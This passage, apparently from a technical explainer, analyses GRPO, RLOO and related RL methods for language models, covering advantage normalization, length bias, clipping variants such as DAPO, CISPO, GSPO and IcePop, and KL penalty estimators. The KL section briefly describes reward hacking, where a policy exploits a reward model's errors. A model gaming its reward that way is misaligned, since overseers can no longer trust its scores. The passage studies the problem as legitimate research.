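GRPO gives the same advantages, 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, to a group with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 as to a group with scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. RLOO gives the best response an advantage of 1.33 in the first group and 0.013 in the second. Under the model of human preference used to train the reward model, people would prefer the best response to the worst 88% of the time in the first group, since σ(2) = 0.88, but only 50.5% of the time in the second. GRPO therefore makes a full-sized update from a difference that people would hardly notice and that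 may be only error in the reward model.

*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies, avoids dividing by the standard deviation for this reason. It adds a small quality bonus, weighted by λ, to a pass-or-fail reward so that groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed still provide a signal. The standard deviation in such a group is proportional to λ, so dividing by it would largely cancel λ and make the bonus count as much as success. The method instead uses RLOO's advantages, which stay small when λ is small.

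Dividing by the standard deviation also biases the gradient estimate, as *ViRA* (2026) points out, because the standard deviation depends on the response's own reward. In a group of two with unequal scores, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however large the gap. Suppose a cautious opening always scores 1.0, while a bold one scores 1.1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.66. When a pair contains one of each, the bold response scores higher 60% of the time, so on average GRPO makes the bold opening more likely, while RLOO makes it less likely. This effect fades in larger groups because their standard deviation settles near a fixed value for each prompt, leaving only a difference in weight between prompts.

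### Pass-or-fail rewards and the arcsine

For rewards of 0 and 1, this difference in weight has an exact form. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, the advantages are therefore

right: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

wrong: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

Subtracting the mean leaves the expected gradient at ∇p, so the division turns it into ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule this is the gradient of

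2 arcsin √p

averaged over problems. RLOO maximizes the average of p itself. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the success probability for finite groups too. For pass-or-fail rewards, then, the division does not change the average direction of the update for any single problem.

GRPO weights a small gain in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The last column below gives the weight for groups of eight, which is the average standard deviation of such a group divided by p(1 − p).

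| Success rate p | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Weight, large groups | Weight, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 | 2.61 |

In large groups, GRPO gives a problem with a 1% success rate five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. In groups of eight, the ratio is only 1.4. Most groups of eight for the harder problem contain no correct answer and produce no update. When a group contains one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, compared with about 9.95 for a correct answer in a large group.

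∇p is small for very hard and very easy problems, so a larger weight does not necessarily produce a larger update. If one logit controls p, the derivative of p with respect to that logit is p(1 − p). In large groups, the expected update is therefore √(p(1 − p)) with GRPO's division by the standard deviation and p(1 − p) without it. Both are largest at p = 0.5. Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to the solve rates in Big-Math and found that problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time accounted for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were closer, at 14.3% and 17.0% respectively.

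The emphasis on hard problems also adds noise. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when a group has only one success, the update reinforces only that response. In a group of 16, its advantage is 3.87, against −0.26 for each failure. Every token in the successful response gets the 3.87 advantage, even if the response reached the right answer by luck.

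Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also weakens the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes an idealized GRPO that fully solves the penalized problem in each round, using the previous policy's success rate p to set the advantages. The new policy's log-odds of success equal the reference model's log-odds plus 1/(β√(p(1 − p))). If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β = 1, the success rate settles at 45%. Without the division, the added term would be 1/β and the success rate would be 23%.

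### Averaging over length

Suppose a group has two right and two wrong answers, so that every advantage is +1 or −1. One wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. In the policy gradient derived from the expected reward, every token in both wrong answers would have a weight of −1. GRPO's factor 1/|y_i| changes the weight of each token to −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. GRPO therefore penalizes each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as much. Among right answers, it reinforces each token of a shorter answer more strongly.

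Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this bias partly explains why responses grow longer during training, which is often taken as a sign of better reasoning. They found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, where it predates GRPO.

Their own figures for R1-Zero don't show the pattern clearly. They compared the length of its answers on 500 MATH problems with that of its base model's answers. Right answers grew from 621 to 4,965 characters on average, and wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, but the bias should have lengthened the wrong ones more. The comparison is imperfect because the two models fail on different problems. It is also unclear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias, since the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses one probability ratio per response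 and does not divide by length.

### Dr. GRPO's corrections

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. It also divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each response's own length. The result is essentially PPO's clipped objective with RLOO's advantage.

The team compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using MATH problems and rewards of 0 and 1. Under both algorithms, rewards and response lengths rose together at first. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO curbed this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar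 difference in length. The experiments removed both divisions at once. The shorter answers would be expected from the length correction, but the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, corrects the length bias in another way. Its token-level loss sums the terms of all tokens in a group and divides by the group's total token count. If the four answers above have 2,000 tokens in total, every token has a weight of +1/2,000 or −1/2,000. The team was concerned that averaging within each response taught the policy too little from good long answers and penalized long stretches of gibberish too lightly. The change raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42, but the team found that it made training more stable.

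### The case for keeping the standard deviation

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation as a form of adaptive step size. In the example with one logit, plain gradient steps are 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, because the success rate changes that much more slowly with the logit. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this ratio to five. Ge and Liang prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than REINFORCE without normalization. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable. Their theory predicts a gain only when prompts differ enough.

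Bay and Yearick found a clearer benefit in a simulation with 6,000 problems. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. But each problem had its own parameter, so updates for hard problems could not worsen results on the others, as they could in a language model. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's update is also at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate, which may explain part of the gap.

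Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is easier to justify for checked answers than for RLHF. With pass-or-fail rewards, a small standard deviation means the problem is very hard or very easy for the policy, but the difference between right and wrong answers is still real. With a reward model, a small standard deviation may just mean that the responses are equally good.

### Groups with equal rewards

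As in RLOO, a group whose responses all get the same reward has no effect on the policy. Each reward equals the group mean, so the advantages are zero, and programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For a problem with a success rate of 0.1, all the responses are wrong in 43% of groups of eight (0.9⁸ = 0.43), and at a success rate of 0.01, this rises to 92%. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct answers. *DAPO* notes that fewer prompts then contribute to each batch, which makes the gradient noisier.

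Its remedy is dynamic sampling. The program draws a batch of prompts, samples a group for each and discards the groups that are all right or all wrong. It then draws further prompts until it has enough mixed groups for an update. The team added its changes to GRPO one after another, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 16 responses per prompt:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
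| GRPO | 30 |
| Plus leaving cut-off responses out of the loss | 36 |
| Plus a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Plus a gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| Plus token-level loss | 42 |
| Plus dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, although the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the changes.

Dynamic sampling also requires more generation, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns. With groups of eight, it takes 1.8 groups on average to get a mixed one at p = 0.1, and 13 at p = 0.01. *DAPO* argues that extra prompts need not slow training much, because the longest responses usually determine how long generation takes. It also reports that its run reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the report on a language model for business use,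 describes an adaptive version that improved training efficiency by 53% over DAPO's.

### Does discarding these groups bias the update?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied the mixed groups that remain. At p = 0.1, the group mean should average 0.1. But a mixed group of eight has at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, and the average over mixed groups is 0.176. The baseline is therefore too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones. They conclude that the policy learns too little from hard problems.

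The advantages are biased, but the bias does not carry over to the update. The figures below are for p = 0.1 and groups of eight, with the mean subtracted and no division by the standard deviation.

| Response | True advantage | Average advantage in mixed groups | Share that fall in mixed groups | Average advantage over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.79 | almost 100% | 0.79 |
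| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.17 | 52% | −0.09 |

In mixed groups, the advantage is too small for right answers and too negative for wrong ones. But 48% of wrong answers fall in groups with no right answer, where their advantage is zero. Averaged over all groups, the advantages of right and wrong answers are both exactly 7/8 of their true values, which is the familiar, harmless factor (G − 1)/G. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unbiased when all groups are included.

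Discarding the uniform groups doesn't change this, because they contribute nothing to the gradient. If new prompts replace them, as in *DAPO*, the expected update is divided by the overall share of mixed groups. That share is a single number for the whole training set, so the update gets larger but keeps its direction.

The gradient's direction can change if a program keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. A prompt with p = 0.01 would count 13 times as much as before, and one with p = 0.5 hardly more. The direction can also change if a program discards groups whose rewards are close but not identical, a case that Yang and colleagues analyze for continuous rewards. Those groups would have contributed small updates, so discarding them removes part of the gradient.

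The team's correction, HA-DW, uses a running record of the policy's success to reweight prompts by difficulty. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. Since the average update had no such bias to correct, these gains are better explained by the extra weight given to hard problems.

### GRPO's gradient as an average over pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain why a group mean can replace a critic's estimate of the prompt's value. Their main analysis covers the leave-one-out form without clipping, a KL term or division by the standard deviation, so it applies more directly to RLOO and Dr. GRPO than to GRPO as published, though an appendix extends it to the full algorithm. The gradient estimate for one prompt is the average of the estimates RLOO would give for each pair of responses in the group. Each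 pair's estimate depends on the two rewards only through their difference. In the running example, the first response scores 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5 more than the other three, and the average of these differences is its leave-one-out advantage, 1.33. Statisticians call this kind of average over all pairs a U-statistic, and a theory from the 1940s describes its error.

According to that theory, the estimate is the sum of three parts: the true gradient, the error it would have if the baseline were the prompt's exact value, and a remainder that comes from estimating the baseline. The mean squared error from the second part shrinks like 1/G, while the remainder's shrinks like 1/G². In large groups, the remainder therefore adds little error, and the group mean is nearly as good a baseline as the exact value.

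The same analysis gives a rule for group size. If each update uses a fixed number of responses, N, a larger group size, G, leaves room for fewer prompts. The error from the choice of prompts is proportional to G/N, and the error from estimating the baseline is roughly proportional to 1/(GN). If the constants of proportionality are a and c, the two errors add up to roughly (aG + c/G)/N, which is smallest at G = √(c/a). The best group size therefore depends on the model and the training prompts but not on N. Zhou and colleagues report that their experiments support this. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found another sign that larger groups bring diminishing returns. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the gradients of a group's responses lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group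 had two, four or eight responses.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error, provided the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the gradient. PPO's critic is outside this comparison because its baseline V(s_t) also depends on the tokens generated so far. The theorem therefore shows that a group can replace the critic's estimate for the prompt, but it doesn't cover the critic's estimates for later tokens.

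## When does clipping matter for language models?

GRPO drops PPO's critic but keeps its clipping, while RLOO has neither. How much clipping matters depends on how far the probability ratios move from 1 during training.

### When every ratio is 1

PPO's first step on a fresh batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step, because every ratio is then 1. The same holds for GRPO, and for the whole of training if a program takes only one step per batch. The one condition is that the software that generates the responses gives each token exactly the same probability as the software that trains on them. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the two gradients are then

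PPO: E_t[ A_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) ]

GRPO: E[ (1/G) Σ_i (A_i / |y_i|) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t}) ]

The clipping limit ε appears in neither. Without its divisions by standard deviation and length, GRPO's gradient would be RLOO's times (G − 1)/G.

The program still has to compute the ratio, because the gradient passes through it. When the ratio is 1, GRPO's objective equals the average advantage in the group, which is always zero, but its gradient is generally nonzero. A reported loss of zero on a fresh batch therefore doesn't mean that training has stopped.

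### Removing clipping in RLHF

Many RLHF programs take several steps per batch, so their ratios move away from 1. Ahmadian and colleagues tested PPO with models of about 7 billion parameters on summarization and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Less than 5% of the loss was clipped for every combination of dataset and model. When they trained a Llama model on the dialogues without clipping for either the policy or the critic, the reward rose about as fast as before. They then also removed the ratio and set λ = 1, which turned PPO into a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline, and the reward, if anything, improved slightly.

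Their explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic than those of a randomly initialized robot controller. The result applies to short responses. On the dialogue task, responses averaged about 16 tokens under PPO and 61 under RLOO with four samples. The low share of clipped loss is weaker evidence than the ablation, because in later experiments a much smaller share of tokens could make training collapse.

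### What moves the ratios

Clipping matters when a batch of responses is used for several updates, because the policy moves further from the one that generated them with each update. *DAPO* generates 8,192 responses at a time and splits them into 16 minibatches, so the last update uses responses from a policy that is 15 updates old. The change in the policy is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) found that one gradient update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response.

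**Asynchronous generation.** Response lengths vary so much that waiting for the longest one leaves hardware idle, so many systems keep generating while the policy changes. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a reasoning model trained on 480 graphics processors, describes replacing the weights while responses are still being written. A training step took about 1,500 seconds this way and more than twice as long otherwise. The system behind Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter model, stores unfinished responses and lets the updated policy continue them. According to *Every Step Evolves* (2025), this made each training step about 1.5 times as fast. Different policies write the beginning and end of such a response, so no single old policy applies to all of it.

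Generation and training usually run on different software that rounds differently, so the same token can get two different probabilities even when the weights are identical. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, reports a correlation of only about 0.9 between the two sets of probabilities during training in which the reward did not grow. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99, and training then worked.

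With π_gen for the probabilities from the generation software and π_old for those that the training software computes from the same weights, the full ratio has two factors:

π_θ / π_gen = (π_θ / π_old) × (π_old / π_gen)

The factor π_θ / π_old reflects the updates since generation, and π_old / π_gen reflects the numerical mismatch between the generation and training software. Programs that recompute π_old with the training software clip only π_θ / π_old. At the first step this ratio equals 1 however large the mismatch is, so the mismatch cannot trigger clipping.

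### What happens without a correction

RLOO as published contains no ratio and assumes that the responses come from the current policy. If they come from π_gen instead, its estimate is biased. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) shows this for REINFORCE in general. In the earlier example, two responses have rewards of 11 and 10, and each has a probability of 0.5 under the current policy. The true derivative with respect to the first logit is 0.25. If the generation software draws the first response 60% of the time, REINFORCE without a baseline averages 0.6 × 11 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.3, because a constant in the rewards is guaranteed to cancel only if the samples come from the current policy. RLOO averages 0.24, so its baseline removes most of the error. Weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability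 under π_gen restores 0.25.

Such small errors can add up if they push in the same direction at every step. *Every Step Evolves* contains a theorem that the mismatch grows exponentially once it passes a threshold. But the theorem assumes most of this conclusion, namely that the gradient's bias increases the mismatch in proportion to the mismatch's current size.

The experiments are more convincing. On a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, without a correction for the mismatch, GRPO's reward collapsed after 180 to 200 steps, its gradients exploded, and the two programs' probabilities rapidly diverged. With either of two corrections, training stayed stable for 600 steps.

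Correcting the bias may not be enough. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several policy gradients on the same sanity test as the BPCO experiments. A version with token-level importance weights but no limit on the policy's movement eventually collapsed, even though learning rates in this kind of training are commonly as low as 0.000001. A version with GRPO-style clipping anchored to recomputed probabilities also collapsed. To confirm that the anchor was the cause, the team changed only the anchor of a stable method, from π_gen to the recomputed π_old, and that method collapsed as well.

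### Why a ratio limit treats tokens unevenly

With ε = 0.2, PPO clips a good token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.013, a ratio of 1.3, but not one whose probability rises from 0.85 to 0.99, a ratio of 1.16. The second increase is 0.14, about 47 times as large as the first. A bad token's probability can also fall from 0.99 to 0.80 without its ratio reaching the lower limit of 0.8.

In a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, many useful ones start with a low probability. In MiniMax's early runs, the base model rarely produced words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a reconsideration of the argument. Their probability ratios rose sharply after the first update, so clipping excluded them from the remaining updates on that batch.

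Qi and colleagues tested the effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by removing the ratio limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best and made training considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit kept responses diverse but sped up training only a little. Removing only the lower limit made the model learn quickly at first, but its responses then lost their variety and the reward fell.

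### Asymmetric and absolute limits

*DAPO* keeps PPO's formula but gives the two sides different limits:

min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_t ), with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28

*DAPO* raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 because GRPO's responses to the same prompt were becoming nearly identical. The higher limit gives improbable tokens more room to grow. The paper left the lower limit unchanged, arguing that widening it would drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. The change kept the responses more varied and accounted for two of the 20 points by which *DAPO* beat GRPO on AIME 2024. Clipping still leaves improbable tokens less room to grow than probable ones, since a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.0128, instead of 0.012, before its gradient vanishes.

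Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), the clipping rule that stabilized the BPCO experiments, comes from Qi and colleagues' 2026 paper. It maximizes

E[ Σ_t M_t ρ_t A_t ]

where ρ_t is the ratio to π_gen. The mask M_t is 0 if the token's probability has moved by more than δ and the update would push its ratio further from 1, and is 1 otherwise. In the simplest version, the movement is

D_t = | π_θ(y_t | s_t) − π_gen(y_t | s_t) |

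With δ = 0.1, the rise from 0.01 to 0.013 keeps its gradient and the rise from 0.85 to 0.99 loses it.

This version still measures the change in probability for only one token. In the earlier example, where the old policy's probabilities changed from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, D_t is zero if the first token is sampled, although the policy has changed a lot. Another version compares the 20 most probable tokens, which would detect the change but uses more computing resources. In the team's experiments, both versions performed about equally well.

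DPPO reached nearly perfect reward on the sanity test. The team then searched for the weakest mask that would stabilize the unlimited policy gradient. Blocking updates to bad tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, but a threshold of 0.8 was not. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the 0.5 threshold. The team suggests that these few updates do so much damage probably because heavily penalizing a token the model considers probable corrupts what it has learned. On larger models trained on about 13,000 mathematical problems, DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than GRPO with *DAPO*'s limits.

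The paper also tests RLHF with a learned reward model, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. DPPO's reward rose faster than GRPO's and ended higher. Replacing the ratio limit could hardly have made such a difference if the limit had been inactive in these runs. This is compatible with the result of Ahmadian and colleagues, who also found that less clipping did no harm. However, a higher score from a learned reward model does not necessarily mean better answers.

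### Limiting the weight instead of the gradient

MiniMax's method, clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization (CISPO), never sets a token's gradient to zero. It treats the ratio as a fixed weight on an ordinary policy gradient and caps the weight:

J_CISPO(θ) = E[ (1 / Σ_i |y_i|) Σ_i Σ_t w_{i,t} A_i log π_θ(y_{i,t} | s_{i,t}) ], with w_{i,t} = min( ρ_{i,t}, 1 + ε_high )

The program holds w_{i,t} constant during differentiation. A rare good token with a ratio of 100 therefore keeps a weight of 1 + ε_high, whereas PPO would give it a weight of 0. The weight has no lower limit, so the penalty on a bad token shrinks gradually as its probability falls.

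The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies A ∇ log π_θ in four cases. It uses ε = 0.2 for PPO and GRPO, δ = 0.1 for DPPO, and an upper limit of 1.28 for DAPO and CISPO.

| Change in probability | Advantage | PPO, GRPO | DAPO | DPPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.013 | positive | 0 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| 0.85 to 0.99 | positive | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | negative | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
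| 0.10 to 0.04 | negative | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and *DAPO* on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. CISPO did better than both on AIME 2024 after the same number of training steps, and matched *DAPO* in half the steps. The company was still using CISPO for the models in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms.

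Qi and colleagues found the opposite. CISPO collapsed in their sanity test, earlier than the same gradient did without a cap, and collapsed again on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They suspect that capping the weights biases the gradient against rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. MiniMax had reduced its numerical mismatch before training, which may explain part of the disagreement. This is a guess, because no experiment here varies only the mismatch.

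### One ratio for the whole response

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues developed for Alibaba's Qwen models, computes one ratio per response:

s_i = ( π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )^(1/|y_i|)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO replaces ρ_{i,t} with s_i in PPO's clipped objective, so it keeps or drops all tokens of a response together. The clipping limits are very narrow, 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. The team argues that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. They also argue that a token's ratio cannot correct the distribution because only one token is sampled after each prefix. This second argument is weak, because importance weights need to be right only on average over the batch, and each response is also sampled only once.

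GSPO outperformed GRPO for the same amount of computation on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with four minibatches per batch. Unlike GSPO, GRPO converged only with an extra procedure that stored the experts chosen under the old policy and reused them when computing the ratios. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, which again suggests that the share of clipped tokens is a poor guide to the effect of clipping.

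### Bias and variance of the two kinds of ratio

GSPO's ratio differs from the true importance weight, which is the product of all the token ratios without the exponent 1/|y_i|. The true weight corrects the distribution exactly, but it varies enormously for long responses. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, the product is 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. If every token becomes 1% more likely, it is about 21,000.

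In practice some ratios are above 1 and some below, and they average 1 under the policy that generated the tokens. Suppose that each of 1,000 ratios is independently either above or below 1 by the same amount, with equal chances:

| Deviation per token | Variance of one token's weight | Median weight of a response | Variance of a response's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
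| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.29 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.007 | 21,000 |

The average weight of a response is 1 in every row. But at 10%, half the responses have a weight of 0.007 or less, and extremely rare responses with huge weights bring the average up to 1. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the number of samples by one plus the variance of the weights. By this formula, 1,000 weighted responses are equivalent to about 670 unweighted ones at 2%, about 82 at 5% and less than one at 10%.

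Token-level weights avoid this variance by ignoring the other tokens' ratios, at the cost of bias. Besides the prefix, the continuation that earned the reward also comes from the older policy. Qi and colleagues (2026) give a bound on the resulting error in the surrogate objective:

2ξ T(T − 1) D²

where ξ is the largest absolute reward, T the maximum length and D the largest total variation distance between the two policies after any prefix. Unlike TRPO's bound, this one is finite without discounting. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, the error is at most 0.02 if D is 0.0001. If D is 0.001 the bound is 2, more than any possible improvement, so it guarantees nothing.

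Cutting off extreme weights is a compromise between the two. One such method gives the whole response its exact weight and rejects the response if that weight is too extreme. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses this method as a baseline. In their FP16 paper, Qi and colleagues describe the approach as more stable than token-level weights but slow to converge.

GSPO's exponent instead reduces the variance by turning the product into an average. In the table's setting, s_i for the median response is 0.9998 at a deviation of 2% and 0.9987 at 5%. Weights this close to 1 correct almost nothing, so GSPO's benefit must come mainly from dropping responses that have drifted too far. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), the training curves for GSPO with and without the importance weights mostly overlap, which supports this reading.

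### Masking extreme mismatches

IcePop, the method that *Every Step Evolves* introduced for Ring-1T, deals with the numerical mismatch separately. It keeps GRPO's clipped term, with π_θ / π_old as the ratio, and multiplies it by

M(k) = k if 0.5 ≤ k ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise, with k = π_old / π_gen

If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the generation software gives it 0.10, then k = 0.2 and IcePop leaves the token out of the gradient. The more common correction, truncated importance sampling, caps large values of k but keeps the token's gradient. The team prefers masking because, it argues, the small disturbances from such tokens build up over a long run even when they are reduced.

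IcePop raised the 16.8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score from 63% by over 14%, and finished about 6% ahead of truncated importance sampling in relative terms. It masked only one or two tokens per thousand. The choice of range matters, since narrowing it to between 0.5 and 2 immediately made training unstable. *INTELLECT-3* also uses limits of 0.5 and 5, and masks for a similar reason, to avoid noisy updates from excessive ratios.

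Qi and colleagues point out that masks and weights improve the policy as the training software computes it, whereas users receive responses from the generation software. They instead reduce the rounding errors behind the mismatch by switching from BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, to FP16. BF16 has 7 bits for the fraction, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. FP16 has 10 bits, which brings that number down to about 1.001. FP16 covers a much smaller range of magnitudes, so programs must scale the loss up before backpropagation to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. Qi and colleagues report that the switch nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable with several algorithms, including GRPO, GSPO and a plain policy gradient. Higher precision does not help with responses from an older policy, so asynchronous systems still need some limit on how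 far the policy moves.

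## Where should the KL penalty go?

The KL penalty can limit the policy's total drift, because the reference model stays fixed. Clipping only limits the change from the old policy, which is itself updated with every batch. A token whose probability starts at 0.20 and grows by 20% per batch never exceeds PPO's limit, yet after five batches its probability is 0.50.

### Why RLHF needs a limit

The penalty guards against reward hacking, also called reward over-optimization, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it grows with distance from the initial policy. Because human labels are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people and labeled 100,000 comparisons. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized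 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Under PPO it first rose and then fell, approximately as

R = d (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Beyond it, the proxy's score keeps improving while the gold score gets worse.

More preference data moves the peak outward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

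σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Divergence beyond the logarithm cannot raise this bound, and ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to it. The predicted dependence on M fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, although these used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of responses, not policy gradients.

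The limit may not have to be an explicit penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied β in PPO, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. PPO also discourages large changes from the old policy, which slowed the drift from the initial policy. This seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty did, though the team couldn't explain why. They warn that these results may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

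### Three estimates of the divergence

Programs estimate the divergence from the sampled tokens, because the exact value would require a sum over all responses. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compares three estimators. With u = π_ref(y_t | s_t) / π_θ(y_t | s_t), they are

k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence. It has the right average but is negative whenever the policy gives the sampled token a lower probability than the reference does. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over tokens sampled from the policy, because multiplying u by π_θ gives π_ref, whose probabilities sum to 1, so k3 also has the right average. It is never negative, because ln u is never greater than u − 1. k2 is never negative either, but it is biased. The table shows all three for a vocabulary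 of two tokens.

| Token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.105 |

k3's advantage is greatest when the two distributions are close. In Schulman's test with normal distributions, k1's standard deviation was 20 times the true divergence when that was 0.005, and k3's was 1.4 times. At a true divergence of 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7.

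### Why an unbiased estimate can have the wrong gradient

PPO and RLOO usually subtract k1 from the reward before computing advantages, whereas GRPO adds k3 to the loss as a separate term. Both estimators average to the true divergence, so the choice looks like a detail. But training uses the gradient of the penalty rather than its value. For a single choice of token, and for any unbiased estimator k, the divergence is

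KL = Σ_y π_θ(y) k(y)

and the weights θ affect both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇ log π_θ ].

If the penalty is in the reward, the program treats k as a constant and computes only the second term. If the penalty is in the loss, automatic differentiation passes through k but not through the sampling, so the program computes only the first term. Either way, the program omits one term, which is harmless only if that term is zero.

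For k1, the first term is E[ ∇ log π_θ ], which is zero by the same proof that justifies baselines. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss gives a gradient that is zero on average and adds only noise.

For k3, the derivative of u is −u ∇ log π_θ, so ∇k3 = (1 − u) ∇ log π_θ. Its average is

−E[ u ∇ log π_θ ] = −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇ log π_θ(y) = ∇KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ).

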